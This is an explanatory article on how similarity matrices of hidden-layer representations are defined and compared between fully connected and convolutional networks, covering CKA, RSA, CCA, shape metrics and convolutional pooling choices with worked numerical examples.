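# Comparing similarity matrices of hidden representations in fully connected and convolutional networks

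## What is a similarity matrix of hidden representations, and why compare it between architectures?

An artificial neural network passes its input, such as the pixel values of an image, through one or more hidden layers to produce an output, such as a label or a number. Each unit in a hidden layer produces one number for every input, and the list of these numbers across the layer is the input's hidden representation. A similarity matrix records how alike these representations are for a fixed set of inputs, called the probe inputs. It has a row and a column for each probe input, and each entry is the inner product of two representations (the sum of their unit-by-unit products) divided by the number of hidden units.

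Training changes a network's weights, so it can change which inputs have similar representations. This may happen differently in fully connected networks, where every unit receives the whole input, and in convolutional networks, where each unit receives a small region of it and many units share the same weights. *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues, 2023) builds on earlier experiments in which fully connected networks of ordinary width tended to predict worse than idealised ones with infinitely many hidden units, whereas convolutional networks of ordinary width often beat their infinite counterparts. In the standard theory, infinite networks keep the hidden features they had at random initialisation. Convolutional networks therefore seem to benefit from changing their features in a way that fully connected networks do not. Comparing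 similarity matrices from before and after training is a way to look for this difference in the hidden layer itself, not only in the error rate.

### Fully connected and convolutional layers

With a single hidden layer, a fully connected network computes

h_i(x) = (1/√N₀) Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_i v_i σ(h_i(x))

Here x is an input of N₀ numbers, W_ij is the weight on the connection from the j-th input number to the i-th hidden unit, and b_i is a constant. The sum h_i(x) is the unit's pre-activation, and σ(h_i(x)) is its activation, where σ is a fixed function such as the hyperbolic tangent. The second line adds up the N activations, weighted by v_i, to give the output. Training adjusts W, b and v. The factors in front of the sums keep them at a moderate size as the number of terms grows.

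A convolutional layer replaces the full row of weights with a filter, a short list of M weights that the layer applies at one place in the input after another. For a one-dimensional input the formulas become

h_i^a(x) = (1/√M) Σ_m W_m^a x_(Si+m)

f(x) = (1/√(N_c n)) Σ_i Σ_a v_i^a σ(h_i^a(x))

The index a runs over N_c filters and the index i over n = N₀/S positions, where the stride S is the distance between adjacent positions. The M input numbers under the filter at one position form a patch, and the outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. Weight sharing means that the filter weights W_m^a are the same at every position, so they have no index i. The output weights v_i^a depend on position, so the network can still weigh the same feature differently in different places.

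For images, the patch is a square. In one experiment, Aiudi and colleagues cut 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images into four 14-by-14 patches, so each filter produced four numbers per image. A 28-by-28 filter fits in only one position, which makes the network fully connected.

Convolution thus combines local connections with shared weights. A locally connected network has the same patches as a convolutional one but uses a separate filter at each position. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) describes fully connected, locally connected and convolutional layers in one notation, where w_ij is the weight from input j to unit i. In a fully connected layer, every input connects to every unit. In a locally connected layer, w_ij is zero unless i and j are close together. In a convolutional layer, w_ij also depends only on the difference i − j. With twelve inputs, four hidden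 units and non-overlapping patches of three inputs, the fully connected layer has 48 weights, the locally connected layer 12, and the convolutional layer 3.

The locally connected network is a useful control because, without it, a difference between the fully connected and convolutional networks could come from either locality or weight sharing. Locality seems to matter more for accuracy. In the experiments of *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) on three image datasets, the gap between fully connected and locally connected networks was much larger than the gap between locally connected and convolutional ones. Weight sharing also helps. According to *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (2020), LeCun's 1989 combination of weight sharing and backpropagation was considerably better at recognising digits than locally connected networks.

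*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) isolates the effect of weight sharing in an idealised case with Gaussian inputs and labels from a convolutional "teacher" network. When the input positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected network follows the same learning trajectory as the convolutional one but takes exactly P times as many steps, where P is the number of positions. This correspondence no longer holds when the positions are correlated, as they are in natural images.

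Accuracy and learning speed don't show what happens in the hidden layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), that two networks can give similar outputs from dissimilar representations. An architectural property such as weight sharing might therefore add little accuracy but still determine how training changes the similarity matrix. In the journal version of their work, *Local kernel renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2025), Aiudi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism they describe requires both local connections and weight sharing, and that locally connected networks without weight sharing lack it.

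### The definition, and an example by hand

Let μ and ν label two probe inputs, and write h_i(μ) for the pre-activation of unit i on input μ. The similarity matrix of Aiudi and colleagues is

O(μ,ν) = (1/N) Σ_i σ(h_i(μ)) σ(h_i(ν))

For a convolutional layer, the sum runs over all N_c channels at all n positions, so N = N_c × n. Averaging each channel over positions first gives a different matrix. If R is the table of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, the definition is equivalent to O = RRᵀ/N. Klabunde and colleagues use a broader definition that allows any function that scores a pair of rows, such as the cosine of the angle between them. Unlike the cosine, the inner product also depends on how large the activations are.

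Suppose a layer has two units and σ is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Three inputs give the pre-activations (2, −1), (2, 1) and (−3, 2), so their activations are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). The matrix entry is (2·2 + 0·1)/2 = 2 for inputs 1 and 2, (2·0 + 0·2)/2 = 0 for inputs 1 and 3, and (2·0 + 1·2)/2 = 1 for inputs 2 and 3. The diagonal entries, where each input is paired with itself, are 2, 2.5 and 2.

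| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The entry for inputs 1 and 3 is zero because they have no active unit in common. The entry for inputs 1 and 2 is as large as the entry for input 1 with itself, although the two representations differ, so an off-diagonal entry means little without the diagonal entries. Together, these entries determine the squared distance between the representations of inputs μ and ν, which is N × [O(μ,μ) + O(ν,ν) − 2O(μ,ν)]. For inputs 1 and 2, this gives 2 × (2 + 2.5 − 4) = 1, which matches the squared distance from (2, 0) to (2, 1).

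### Why not compare the units directly?

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) explain in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that subtracting one network's activations from another's, unit by unit, usually gives a meaningless result because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Two copies of a network with different random starts may develop the same feature in unit 3 of one copy and unit 17 of the other. If the layers have different widths, the subtraction is undefined.

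Fully connected and convolutional layers also organize their units differently. Each convolutional unit has a channel and a position, and the other units in its channel apply the same filter elsewhere in the input, whereas fully connected units have no position. A fully connected layer of 300 units and a convolutional layer with 50 channels at four positions (200 units) give activation tables of different shapes, and there is no natural way to match their columns. On 500 probe inputs, however, both layers give a 500 by 500 similarity matrix, and each row and column refers to the same input in both matrices.

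Some methods handle this problem by searching for the best alignment between the two sets of units. Comparing similarity matrices requires no such search, because reordering the units does not change the matrix. Swapping the two units in the example turns every pair (a, b) into (b, a), so each similarity is still the sum of the same products, added in a different order.

Rotating the activation vectors also leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. A quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so the three vectors become (0, 2), (−1, 2) and (−2, 0). The entry for inputs 1 and 2 is still (0·(−1) + 2·2)/2 = 2, and the other entries are also unchanged. In general, a rotation multiplies the activation table R by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning QQᵀ is the identity, so (RQ)(RQ)ᵀ = RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ. Reflections and reorderings of the units are also orthogonal, so they leave the similarity matrix unchanged too.

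This invariance is broader than we need to handle the arbitrary order of units. Some of the rotated activations above are negative, so no layer of rectifiers could produce them, yet their similarity matrix is identical. The matrix therefore has no information about which unit carries a feature. In a convolutional layer, it also has no information about the units' positions. Shuffling all the units across channels and positions doesn't change the matrix, though the shuffled layer is no longer a convolution.

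Other transformations change the matrix. Doubling every activation multiplies it by four, and stretching only one unit changes some entries more than others. Adding a constant to a unit changes the inner products but not the distances. Harvey and colleagues note that two networks have the same matrix of distances exactly when some combination of rotation, reflection and shift maps one set of representations onto the other.

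A comparison could ignore still more and count representations as equal whenever any invertible linear map connects them. One argument for this is that the next layer could undo such a map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue against it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, where they prove that such a measure cannot distinguish between any two representations whose rank equals the number of examples. A layer with at least as many units as there are examples can reach that rank, and convolutional layers are often that wide.

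### Origins in philosophy and neuroscience

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, came to the idea through a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland had argued that closeness between activation patterns captures similarity of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that there was no way to say when two networks, perhaps with different numbers of units, had the same space of activations. Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions need not match so long as the distances between the points do. They measured the distance between hidden activations for every pair of inputs in each network, and then correlated the two lists of distances. (Their journal article on the method followed in 2000.)

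They tried this on small networks that sorted measured colour spectra into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Correlations between networks with three to ten hidden units averaged 0.934, while their correlations with the input patterns averaged only 0.232, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the structure of the inputs. The experiment is good evidence that the method works across widths, but all the networks were fully connected, so it did not test convolution. A task with five colour labels also probably leads any network that solves it to form similar clusters.

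Neuroscientists face a harder version of the same problem, since nobody knows which unit of a computer model should correspond to which neuron or point in a brain scan. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed describing each system by a matrix of dissimilarities between its responses to the same stimuli, then comparing the matrices. The method, usually called RSA, is named after the paper. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call it a "trick" that removes the need to map units onto one another, and describe its use across brain regions, individuals and species. In deep learning, Kornblith and colleagues built on this work with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how well two similarity matrices agree.

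### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest comparison uses one network and one set of probe inputs. Subtracting the similarity matrix before training from the one after training gives the change matrix, ΔK. The units keep their identity during training, so they could be compared one by one, but the results could not be compared with the same measurement in another architecture. Aiudi and colleagues also chose ΔK because they could not directly measure the renormalised kernel in their theory, a matrix that reproduces the trained network's predictions. They treat ΔK as an indirect sign of this kernel, though the two matrices are different.

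Comparing a network's layers with each other can show whether added depth is useful. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network eight times. More than half of the resulting network had representations very similar to those of the last layer. Simple classifiers trained on each layer also stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the extra layers were doing almost nothing.

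Kornblith and colleagues compared the similarity matrices of networks with and without residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Both designs were convolutional, so the result has no direct bearing on fully connected networks. More generally, two trained networks may have different matrices simply because their matrices already differed at random initialization. To find out whether two architectures learn differently, one has to compute ΔK, the change in the matrix during training, for each architecture and then compare the two changes, as Aiudi and colleagues did.

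## How is one similarity matrix compared with another?

A change matrix on 500 probe inputs has 125,250 distinct entries, so most researchers compare two matrices using a single score. There are dozens of these scores, and each is unaffected by some differences between the matrices. Two scores can give different results for the same pair of networks, and can even differ on whether the networks are alike or opposed.

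### The change matrix and three scores

Let K and L be two similarity matrices on the same q probe inputs. When they come from one network before and after training, the change matrix is

ΔK(μ,ν) = K_after(μ,ν) − K_before(μ,ν)

A positive entry in the change matrix means that training increased the inner product of the two inputs' representations. The matrix keeps the sign, size and position of every change but, like the similarity matrix, depends on the scale of the activations. A fair comparison of two architectures therefore needs normalisation, such as dividing by the size of the initial similarity matrix. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) includes the norm of the difference between two similarity matrices among the 24 measures in its benchmark.

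The uncentred cosine treats each matrix as one long list of q² numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

⟨K, L⟩ = Σ_μ Σ_ν K(μ,ν) L(μ,ν)

cos(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩)

Multiplying either matrix by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, so overall scale doesn't count.

Linear CKA is the same cosine after centring. Write r(μ) for the mean of row μ of K and g for the mean of all its entries. Then

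K̄(μ,ν) = K(μ,ν) − r(μ) − r(ν) + g

CKA(K, L) = cos(K̄, L̄)

Centring a similarity matrix has the same effect as subtracting each unit's mean activation over the probe inputs before computing inner products, so CKA ignores the mean as well as the scale. This matters for layers of rectifiers because their activations are never negative. Without centring, the entries of their similarity matrices are never negative either, and this shared positive part makes the matrices of quite different networks look alike.

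The RSA correlation leaves out the diagonal and correlates what remains:

RSA(K, L) = corr(K(μ,ν), L(μ,ν)), taken over the q(q−1)/2 pairs with μ < ν

The Pearson correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two matrices does not depend on the scale or average of those entries. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, depends only on their order. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* recommends rank correlations because brain scans may distort the dissimilarities nonlinearly, which makes it risky to assume a linear relation between a model's values and the brain's. This reason is weaker for artificial networks, because we can read their activations exactly.

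Many researchers apply RSA to distances instead of inner products. This brings the diagonal back in, since distances depend on it too.

The scores also have different ranges. RSA runs from −1 to 1, and CKA runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA's numerator is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, so it can't be negative. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) points out that CKA therefore can't show when two networks arrange the inputs in opposite ways. This made little practical difference in that study's brain data, where CKA and Pearson RSA correlated at 0.91 across brain areas. The cosine between two architectures' change matrices can be negative, because a change matrix can have negative eigenvalues.

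Cosine, CKA and RSA ignore scale, which is their most serious limitation for studying what training does. If training only doubled every activation, each entry of the similarity matrix would quadruple and ΔK would equal three times the initial matrix, but all three measures would give exactly 1 when comparing the matrices before and after training.

### A worked example with four inputs

For example, two networks might give similarity matrices K and L for the same four inputs, both with 1 on the diagonal. K has 0.8 for inputs 1 and 2 and for inputs 3 and 4, and 0.2 for every other pair. L has 0.8 for inputs 1 and 3 and for inputs 2 and 4, and 0.2 for every other pair. The first network groups the inputs into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the second into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Every row of both matrices adds up to 2.2, so the row means and the overall mean are all 0.55. Centring therefore subtracts 0.55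 from each entry.

| Inputs | K | L | K centred | L centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each with itself | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

For the uncentred cosine, the four diagonal entries contribute 4 × 1 = 4 to ⟨K, L⟩. Each off-diagonal pair appears twice, so these pairs contribute 2 × (4 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.04) = 1.44. ⟨K, L⟩ is therefore 5.44. By the same steps, ⟨K, K⟩ = 4 + 2 × (2 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04) = 6.88, and ⟨L, L⟩ is the same. The cosine is 5.44 / 6.88 ≈ 0.79.

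For CKA, the diagonal contributes 4 × 0.45² = 0.81. The off-diagonal pairs contribute 2 × (4 × 0.25 × (−0.35) + 2 × 0.35²) = −0.21, which makes the numerator 0.60. The denominator is 0.81 + 2 × (2 × 0.25² + 4 × 0.35²) = 2.04, so CKA is 0.60 / 2.04 ≈ 0.29.

RSA correlates the six off-diagonal entries of one matrix with those of the other. These entries average 0.4 in each matrix, so an entry of 0.8 deviates from the average by 0.4 and an entry of 0.2 by −0.2. The products of the paired deviations sum to 4 × (0.4 × (−0.2)) + 2 × ((−0.2) × (−0.2)) = −0.24, and the squared deviations in each matrix sum to 2 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.48. The correlation is therefore −0.24 / 0.48 = −0.50. Spearman's correlation is the same because these entries take only two values in each matrix.

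The three scores for this pair of matrices are 0.79, 0.29 and −0.50. The first two differ because centring removes the mean, which lowers the numerator of the cosine from 5.44 to 0.60 and the denominator from 6.88 to 2.04. The 4.84 removed from each comes from the part of the matrices that is the same for all four inputs. That part is identical in K and L, so it pushes the uncentred cosine towards 1.

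The gap between CKA and RSA comes mostly from the diagonal. The only positive part of CKA's numerator is the diagonal's 0.81, which reflects only that each input resembles itself. *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations* (Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner, 2019) uses a variant called RV2 that drops the diagonal, chiefly because the diagonal inflates scores when there are few inputs. Dropping it from the centred matrices above gives −0.21 / 1.23 ≈ −0.17. The remaining difference from RSA's −0.50 arises because CKA subtracts 0.55, a mean that includes the diagonal, whereas RSA subtracts 0.4, the mean of the off-diagonal entries.

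The right score depends on the question. RSA is the better choice for checking whether the networks pair up the same inputs. Their groupings have no pairs in common, and the RSA score of −0.50 is the lowest correlation possible between two lists of six in which two entries are high and four are low. But both networks also keep the four inputs fairly distinct from one another, which raises the CKA score.

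CKA and RSA differ by convention, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that a centred form of RSA is equivalent to CKA. Squared distances are proportional to K(μ,μ) + K(ν,ν) − 2K(μ,ν). Centring a matrix of them removes the first two terms, since each depends on only one input, and leaves −2K̄. The cosine between two centred matrices of squared distances therefore equals CKA.

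### Why full linear invariance fails

Before CKA, the usual methods were based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the score, because the weights can be chosen to undo the map.

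Kornblith and colleagues' theorem on similarity measures unaffected by invertible linear maps has a short proof. Suppose two layers have the same width, with at least as many units as there are probe inputs, and that in each layer no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Each layer's activation vectors can then be extended to a basis of the whole activation space. The linear map that takes each vector in the first basis to the corresponding vector in the second is invertible, and it turns the first layer's activations exactly into the second's. The measure must therefore give both layers the same score against any third layer, regardless of what either has learned.

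In the four-input example, the centred data have at most three dimensions, and K and L both span all three. The canonical correlations therefore all equal 1, and CCA scores the two networks as identical even though their groupings conflict.

Kornblith and colleagues write CKA in a form that shows what CCA lacks. Let u_i and λ_i be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K̄, and v_j and κ_j those of L̄. Then

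CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i κ_j (u_i · v_j)² / √(Σ_i λ_i² × Σ_j κ_j²)

The squared-correlation form of CCA uses the same sum of squared products but gives every direction the same weight. In the example, the eigenvalues of both centred matrices are 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The largest belongs to the contrast between the two groups, which differs between the networks. CKA weights directions by their eigenvalues, so this mismatch lowers its score to (1.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 2.04 ≈ 0.29, as before. CCA discards the eigenvalues, so its score does not reflect the grouping.

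SVCCA and PWCCA are refinements of CCA that reduce this problem but don't fully solve it. SVCCA drops the directions with little variance before applying CCA, typically keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

Another reason to keep the eigenvalues doesn't depend on counting units. Kornblith and colleagues argue that gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, and that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large components. A measure that weights every direction equally ignores this regularity.

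### The layer-matching test of 2019

To check the measures against a known answer, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, the researchers used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy. A measure succeeded if that layer was at the same depth. They left out the final output layer, which left nine candidates, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

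Linear CKA found the right layer in 99.3% of cases. The five CCA-based scores ranged from 1.4% (the mean canonical correlation) to 15.1% (the better of two SVCCA scores), with PWCCA at 11.1%, so none did much better than guessing. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's units from the other's, reached 45.4%. The numerator of CKA, without the division that removes scale, reached only 22.2%, presumably because layers with large activations score highly against almost every layer.

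The more likely cause is the equal weight that CCA gives to directions with almost no variance, which the theorem doesn't need. The theorem itself probably doesn't explain this result, because inputs outnumbered units in every layer. The comparison used the 50,000 training images, and the widest layers in these networks had 16 channels at 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 units.

CCA also did well on Transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on these networks, using 75,804 tokens and twelve sublayers of equal width, and all the measures passed. With activations taken right after each sublayer's main operation, PWCCA matched 96.1% of sublayers and linear CKA matched 86.0%. With activations taken just after a step that rescales each unit, CKA matched 95.6%, while the better CCA score was 87.8%.

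The 2019 result made CKA a standard tool. It is still good evidence that CKA can match corresponding layers in convolutional networks trained from different random seeds, but it is weaker evidence for other uses. The test assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar, which is plausible for networks with the same architecture but has no clear counterpart when one network is fully connected and the other convolutional. A measure could also pass the test by detecting something that varies with depth in every trained network and has little to do with what the network learned.

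### Which measures tell model families apart?

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) set the measures a harder task than earlier studies did. It tested whether each measure scores networks of the same family as more alike than networks of different families. The 35 image models were grouped into six families by architecture (convolutional networks, Transformers and two hybrids, ConvNeXt and Swin) and by whether training used labels. The measures were judged mainly by d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

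Besides RSA, the study tested three measures that map one network's units onto the other's. Soft matching pairs individual units, with partial matches where the widths differ. Procrustes alignment allows any rotation or reflection, and linear predictivity allows any linear map. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), an expanded study by the same group, added CKA and two CCA-based scores.

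Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, instead judged a measure by whether models that scored as similar also behaved similarly. To compare behavior, they trained simple classifiers on the hidden layers of 19 image models and recorded which mistakes each model made on 20 datasets.

| Measure | Family separation (d′), first study | Family separation (d′), expanded study | Correlation with behaviour |
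|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.79 | 3.95 | 0.53 |
| Linear CKA | not tested | 3.91 | 0.66 |
| Soft matching | 3.61 | 3.59 | no figure in the text |
| Procrustes | 3.20 | 2.96 | 0.70 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.38 | 2.09 | 0.30 |
| PWCCA | not tested | 1.55 | not tested |
| SVCCA | not tested | 1.02 | not tested |
| CCA | not tested | not tested | 0.22 |

Both groups found that the most flexible measures did worst. Bo and colleagues observe that a linear map can predict an untrained network's activations from a trained network's with a high score, which makes linear predictivity a poor guide to what training has changed. This is consistent with the theory in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), in which a CKA near 1 guarantees that a linear map will predict one network well from the other, but good linear prediction doesn't guarantee a high CKA. The expanded study dropped both CCA scores from its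 analysis of brain scans because the scans had so many measurement points relative to the 1,000 images that the scores came out too high.

The groups disagree about which of the stricter measures is best. RSA separated the families most clearly in both studies by Wu and colleagues, but soft matching had the highest d′, at 1.61, when Bo and colleagues compared convolutional networks with Transformers. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of families. The 3.79 for RSA is an average over fifteen pairs of families, and without the five pairs that involve ConvNeXt, soft matching would score higher than RSA, at 3.37 to 2.83. For convolutional networks and Transformers that were both trained with labels, soft matching again scores higher than RSA, at 2.07 to 1.79, and Procrustes scores higher than both, at 3.22. The studies also computed RSA differently. Wu and colleagues used Spearman's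 correlation in their first study and Pearson's in the expanded one, while Bo and colleagues used Kendall's.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether a good measure should separate architectures at all. Bo and colleagues found that behaviour easily distinguishes trained from untrained networks, with a d′ of at least 1.68 on every behavioural measure, but hardly distinguishes convolutional networks from Transformers, with a best d′ of 0.61. They conclude that researchers should prefer measures that agree with behaviour. Procrustes agreed with behaviour best, and it also best separated trained from untrained networks, with a d′ of 3.73 compared with 0.57 for CCA.

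Neither standard quite fits a comparison of fully connected and convolutional networks, because outputs may not reveal a difference in the hidden layer, and the two families may already differ before training. The purpose of ΔK is closest to telling trained networks from untrained ones, and the measures that preserve the overall geometry (Procrustes, CKA and RSA) did best at that. However, none of these rankings has been tested on fully connected networks, so they are only a rough guide here. Soft matching can't be computed from similarity matrices.

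### The choice of probe inputs

The choice between CKA and RSA may matter less than the choice of inputs. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech, including trained networks, untrained networks and simple spectral features, with the measured acoustics of vowels in fifteen languages. RSA and CKA ranked the 27 almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Without the untrained networks and other controls, the correlation fell to 0.87, so part of the agreement had come from the easy distinction between trained networks and controls.

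They then kept the measure and the number of English vowels fixed, and changed which vowels they compared. The gap between trained networks and spectral features differed by 0.146 on average between two random selections of five vowels, although the gap itself was only 0.0545. Using more vowels didn't shift the average gap, but it made the ranking of models more stable across selections.

Each row of the speech matrices stood for a whole vowel category, averaged over many recordings, and there were at most 28 rows. A similarity matrix built from hundreds of single images should be less fragile, though that can't be inferred from the speech data. In any case, a difference between two architectures is more credible if it also appears with a second set of images.

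## How is the matrix computed for a convolutional layer?

A fully connected layer gives one activation vector per input, so its similarity matrix follows directly from the definition. A convolutional layer gives one vector per position. With 50 channels and four positions, each image has four vectors of 50 numbers, and researchers must choose how to reduce the comparison of two images to a single number. This choice can make a convolutional layer look identical to a fully connected one or completely different.

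### Four ways to compare two inputs

The similarity between position i of input μ and position j of input ν is

s_ij(μ,ν) = (1/N_c) Σ_a σ(h_i^a(μ)) σ(h_j^a(ν))

where a runs over the N_c channels. With n positions, each pair of inputs has an n by n table of these numbers. In a randomly initialised layer, the table approaches the local kernel of Aiudi and colleagues as the number of channels grows. The usual methods differ in which parts of the table they use.

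Flattening treats every channel at every position as a separate coordinate. It multiplies activations only at the same position, so it averages the diagonal of the table:

O_flat = (1/n) Σ_i s_ii

This is the version that Aiudi and colleagues use. Pooling averages each channel over positions before comparing inputs, which is the same as averaging the whole table:

O_pool = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij

Position matching pairs each position in one input with a different position in the other, choosing the pairing π with the largest total similarity:

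O_match = (1/n) max_π Σ_i s_iπ(i)

A researcher can also keep the whole table by treating each position of each input as a separate sample with its own row. A set of 500 images with four positions each then gives a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix instead of a 500 by 500 one.

A fully connected layer in effect has one position, with each unit as a channel, so its table has a single entry and all four methods give the same number. The choice of method therefore affects only the convolutional layers.

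### An example with two inputs

Suppose the inputs are A = (1,1,0,0) and B = (0,0,1,1), each divided into two non-overlapping patches of length two. The units are linear and have no bias, and their weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one.

In the fully connected layer, a unit computes (W₁ + W₂)/√4 for A and (W₃ + W₄)/√4 for B. The expected square of each is 2/4 = 0.5, which is the self-similarity. The two sums share no weights, so the expected similarity of A and B is 0. In a layer of 200 units, the similarity would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

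In the convolutional layer, each filter has only two weights. Its output is g = (W₁ + W₂)/√2 on the patch (1,1) and 0 on the patch (0,0), so a channel gives (g, 0) for A and (0, g) for B. Since the expected value of g² is 1, flattening gives an expected self-similarity of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and a cross-similarity of (g·0 + 0·g)/2 = 0. These match the expected values in the fully connected layer.

With pooling, the channel's average is g/2 for both inputs. The cross-similarity and both self-similarities are then 0.25. Dividing the cross-similarity by the geometric mean of the self-similarities gives a normalised similarity of 1, compared with 0 after flattening.

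A researcher who pools would conclude that the two architectures represent these inputs very differently, while one who flattens would find no difference. Both would be using the same network with the same weights, so the measured difference comes from the choice of pooling. Pooling does reveal that the layer shares weights across positions. In a locally connected layer, the filters at the two positions would be independent, so the expected pooled similarity of A and B would be 0.

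The expected flattened and fully connected matrices are equal for any set of inputs, not just A and B, when the units are linear and their patches don't overlap. This is because the inner products of corresponding patches add up to the inner product of the whole inputs. The matrices need not be equal for nonlinear units.

### Which changes of position does each method ignore?

| Method | A with B | A with itself | Normalised similarity | Rearrangements of one input's activations that have no effect |
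|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | None in general |
| Pooling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | Any, even a different one in each channel |
| Position matching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Any, if all channels move together |
| Positions as samples | 1 for one pair of positions, 0 for the other three | 1 for one pair of positions, 0 for the other three | No single value | None in general, since the entries move to other rows |

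Pooling discards more information than matching does. Suppose each image has two positions, and one channel detects horizontal edges while another detects vertical edges. One image has both edges at position 1, and a second image has the horizontal edge at position 1 and the vertical edge at position 2. If each detection counts as 1, both channels average 0.5 in both images, so their normalised pooled similarity is 1. Their matched similarity is only 0.5, because reordering whole positions can't put the second image's two edges at the same position.

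Moving the content of an image doesn't always just rearrange its activations. Moving A one place to the right gives (0,1,1,0), which splits the content between the two patches. For linear units, matching gives a normalised similarity of 0.5 between A and the shifted image, although their pooled activations are the same. For rectifiers, the pooled activations differ whenever the filter's two weights have opposite signs. Pooled activations are therefore only guaranteed to stay the same when the shift is a whole number of strides and nothing is lost at the edges.

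With flattening, shifting one input can change the matrix, but shuffling the units in the same way for every input does not. This matters when comparing two convolutional networks if their spatial layout is part of the question.

### Shape metrics

To take layout into account, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, changed which alignments between two networks are allowed. A shape metric is the distance that remains between two activation tables X and Y after the best allowed alignment T:

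d(X, Y) = min_T ‖X − YT‖

The allowed alignments must preserve distances, and it must be possible to combine and undo them. The metric then obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. RSA with Spearman's correlation doesn't guarantee the triangle inequality, and Williams and colleagues found violations in 14 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions.

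If T can be any rotation or reflection of the flattened units, scrambling the positions does not change the distance. The convolutional version allows any rotation or reflection of the channels but only circular shifts of the positions, in which values that move past one edge reappear at the opposite edge. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the original images were equivalent to a shifted set but not to a scrambled set under the convolutional version, while all three sets were equivalent under the flattened version.

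When Williams and colleagues searched all possible shifts between pairs of convolutional layers, the best shift was usually close to zero. They therefore dropped the shifts and applied the same rotation of the channels at every position, which amounts to treating positions as samples. This reduces computation by at least a factor of the number of positions. The convolutional distance also approached its final value with fewer images, whereas the flattened distance was still rising with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

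They applied this simpler metric to 2,000 image networks of different designs. Even the first layer gave moderately good predictions of test accuracy. That layer had the same design in every network, so they attribute the differences in it to training. Treating positions as samples can therefore detect effects of training, at least between convolutional networks.

### Positions as samples and SVCCA

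*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) had already used positions as samples to correlate individual units across four image networks. A sample was a convolutional channel's activation at one position in one image, or a fully connected unit's activation on one image. The first convolutional layer had 55 by 55 positions, so each image gave 3,025 samples per channel but only one per fully connected unit. This works for correlating units of the same layer in two networks, as the paper did, but it doesn't give matrices that can be compared between convolutional and fully connected layers, because their rows stand for different things.

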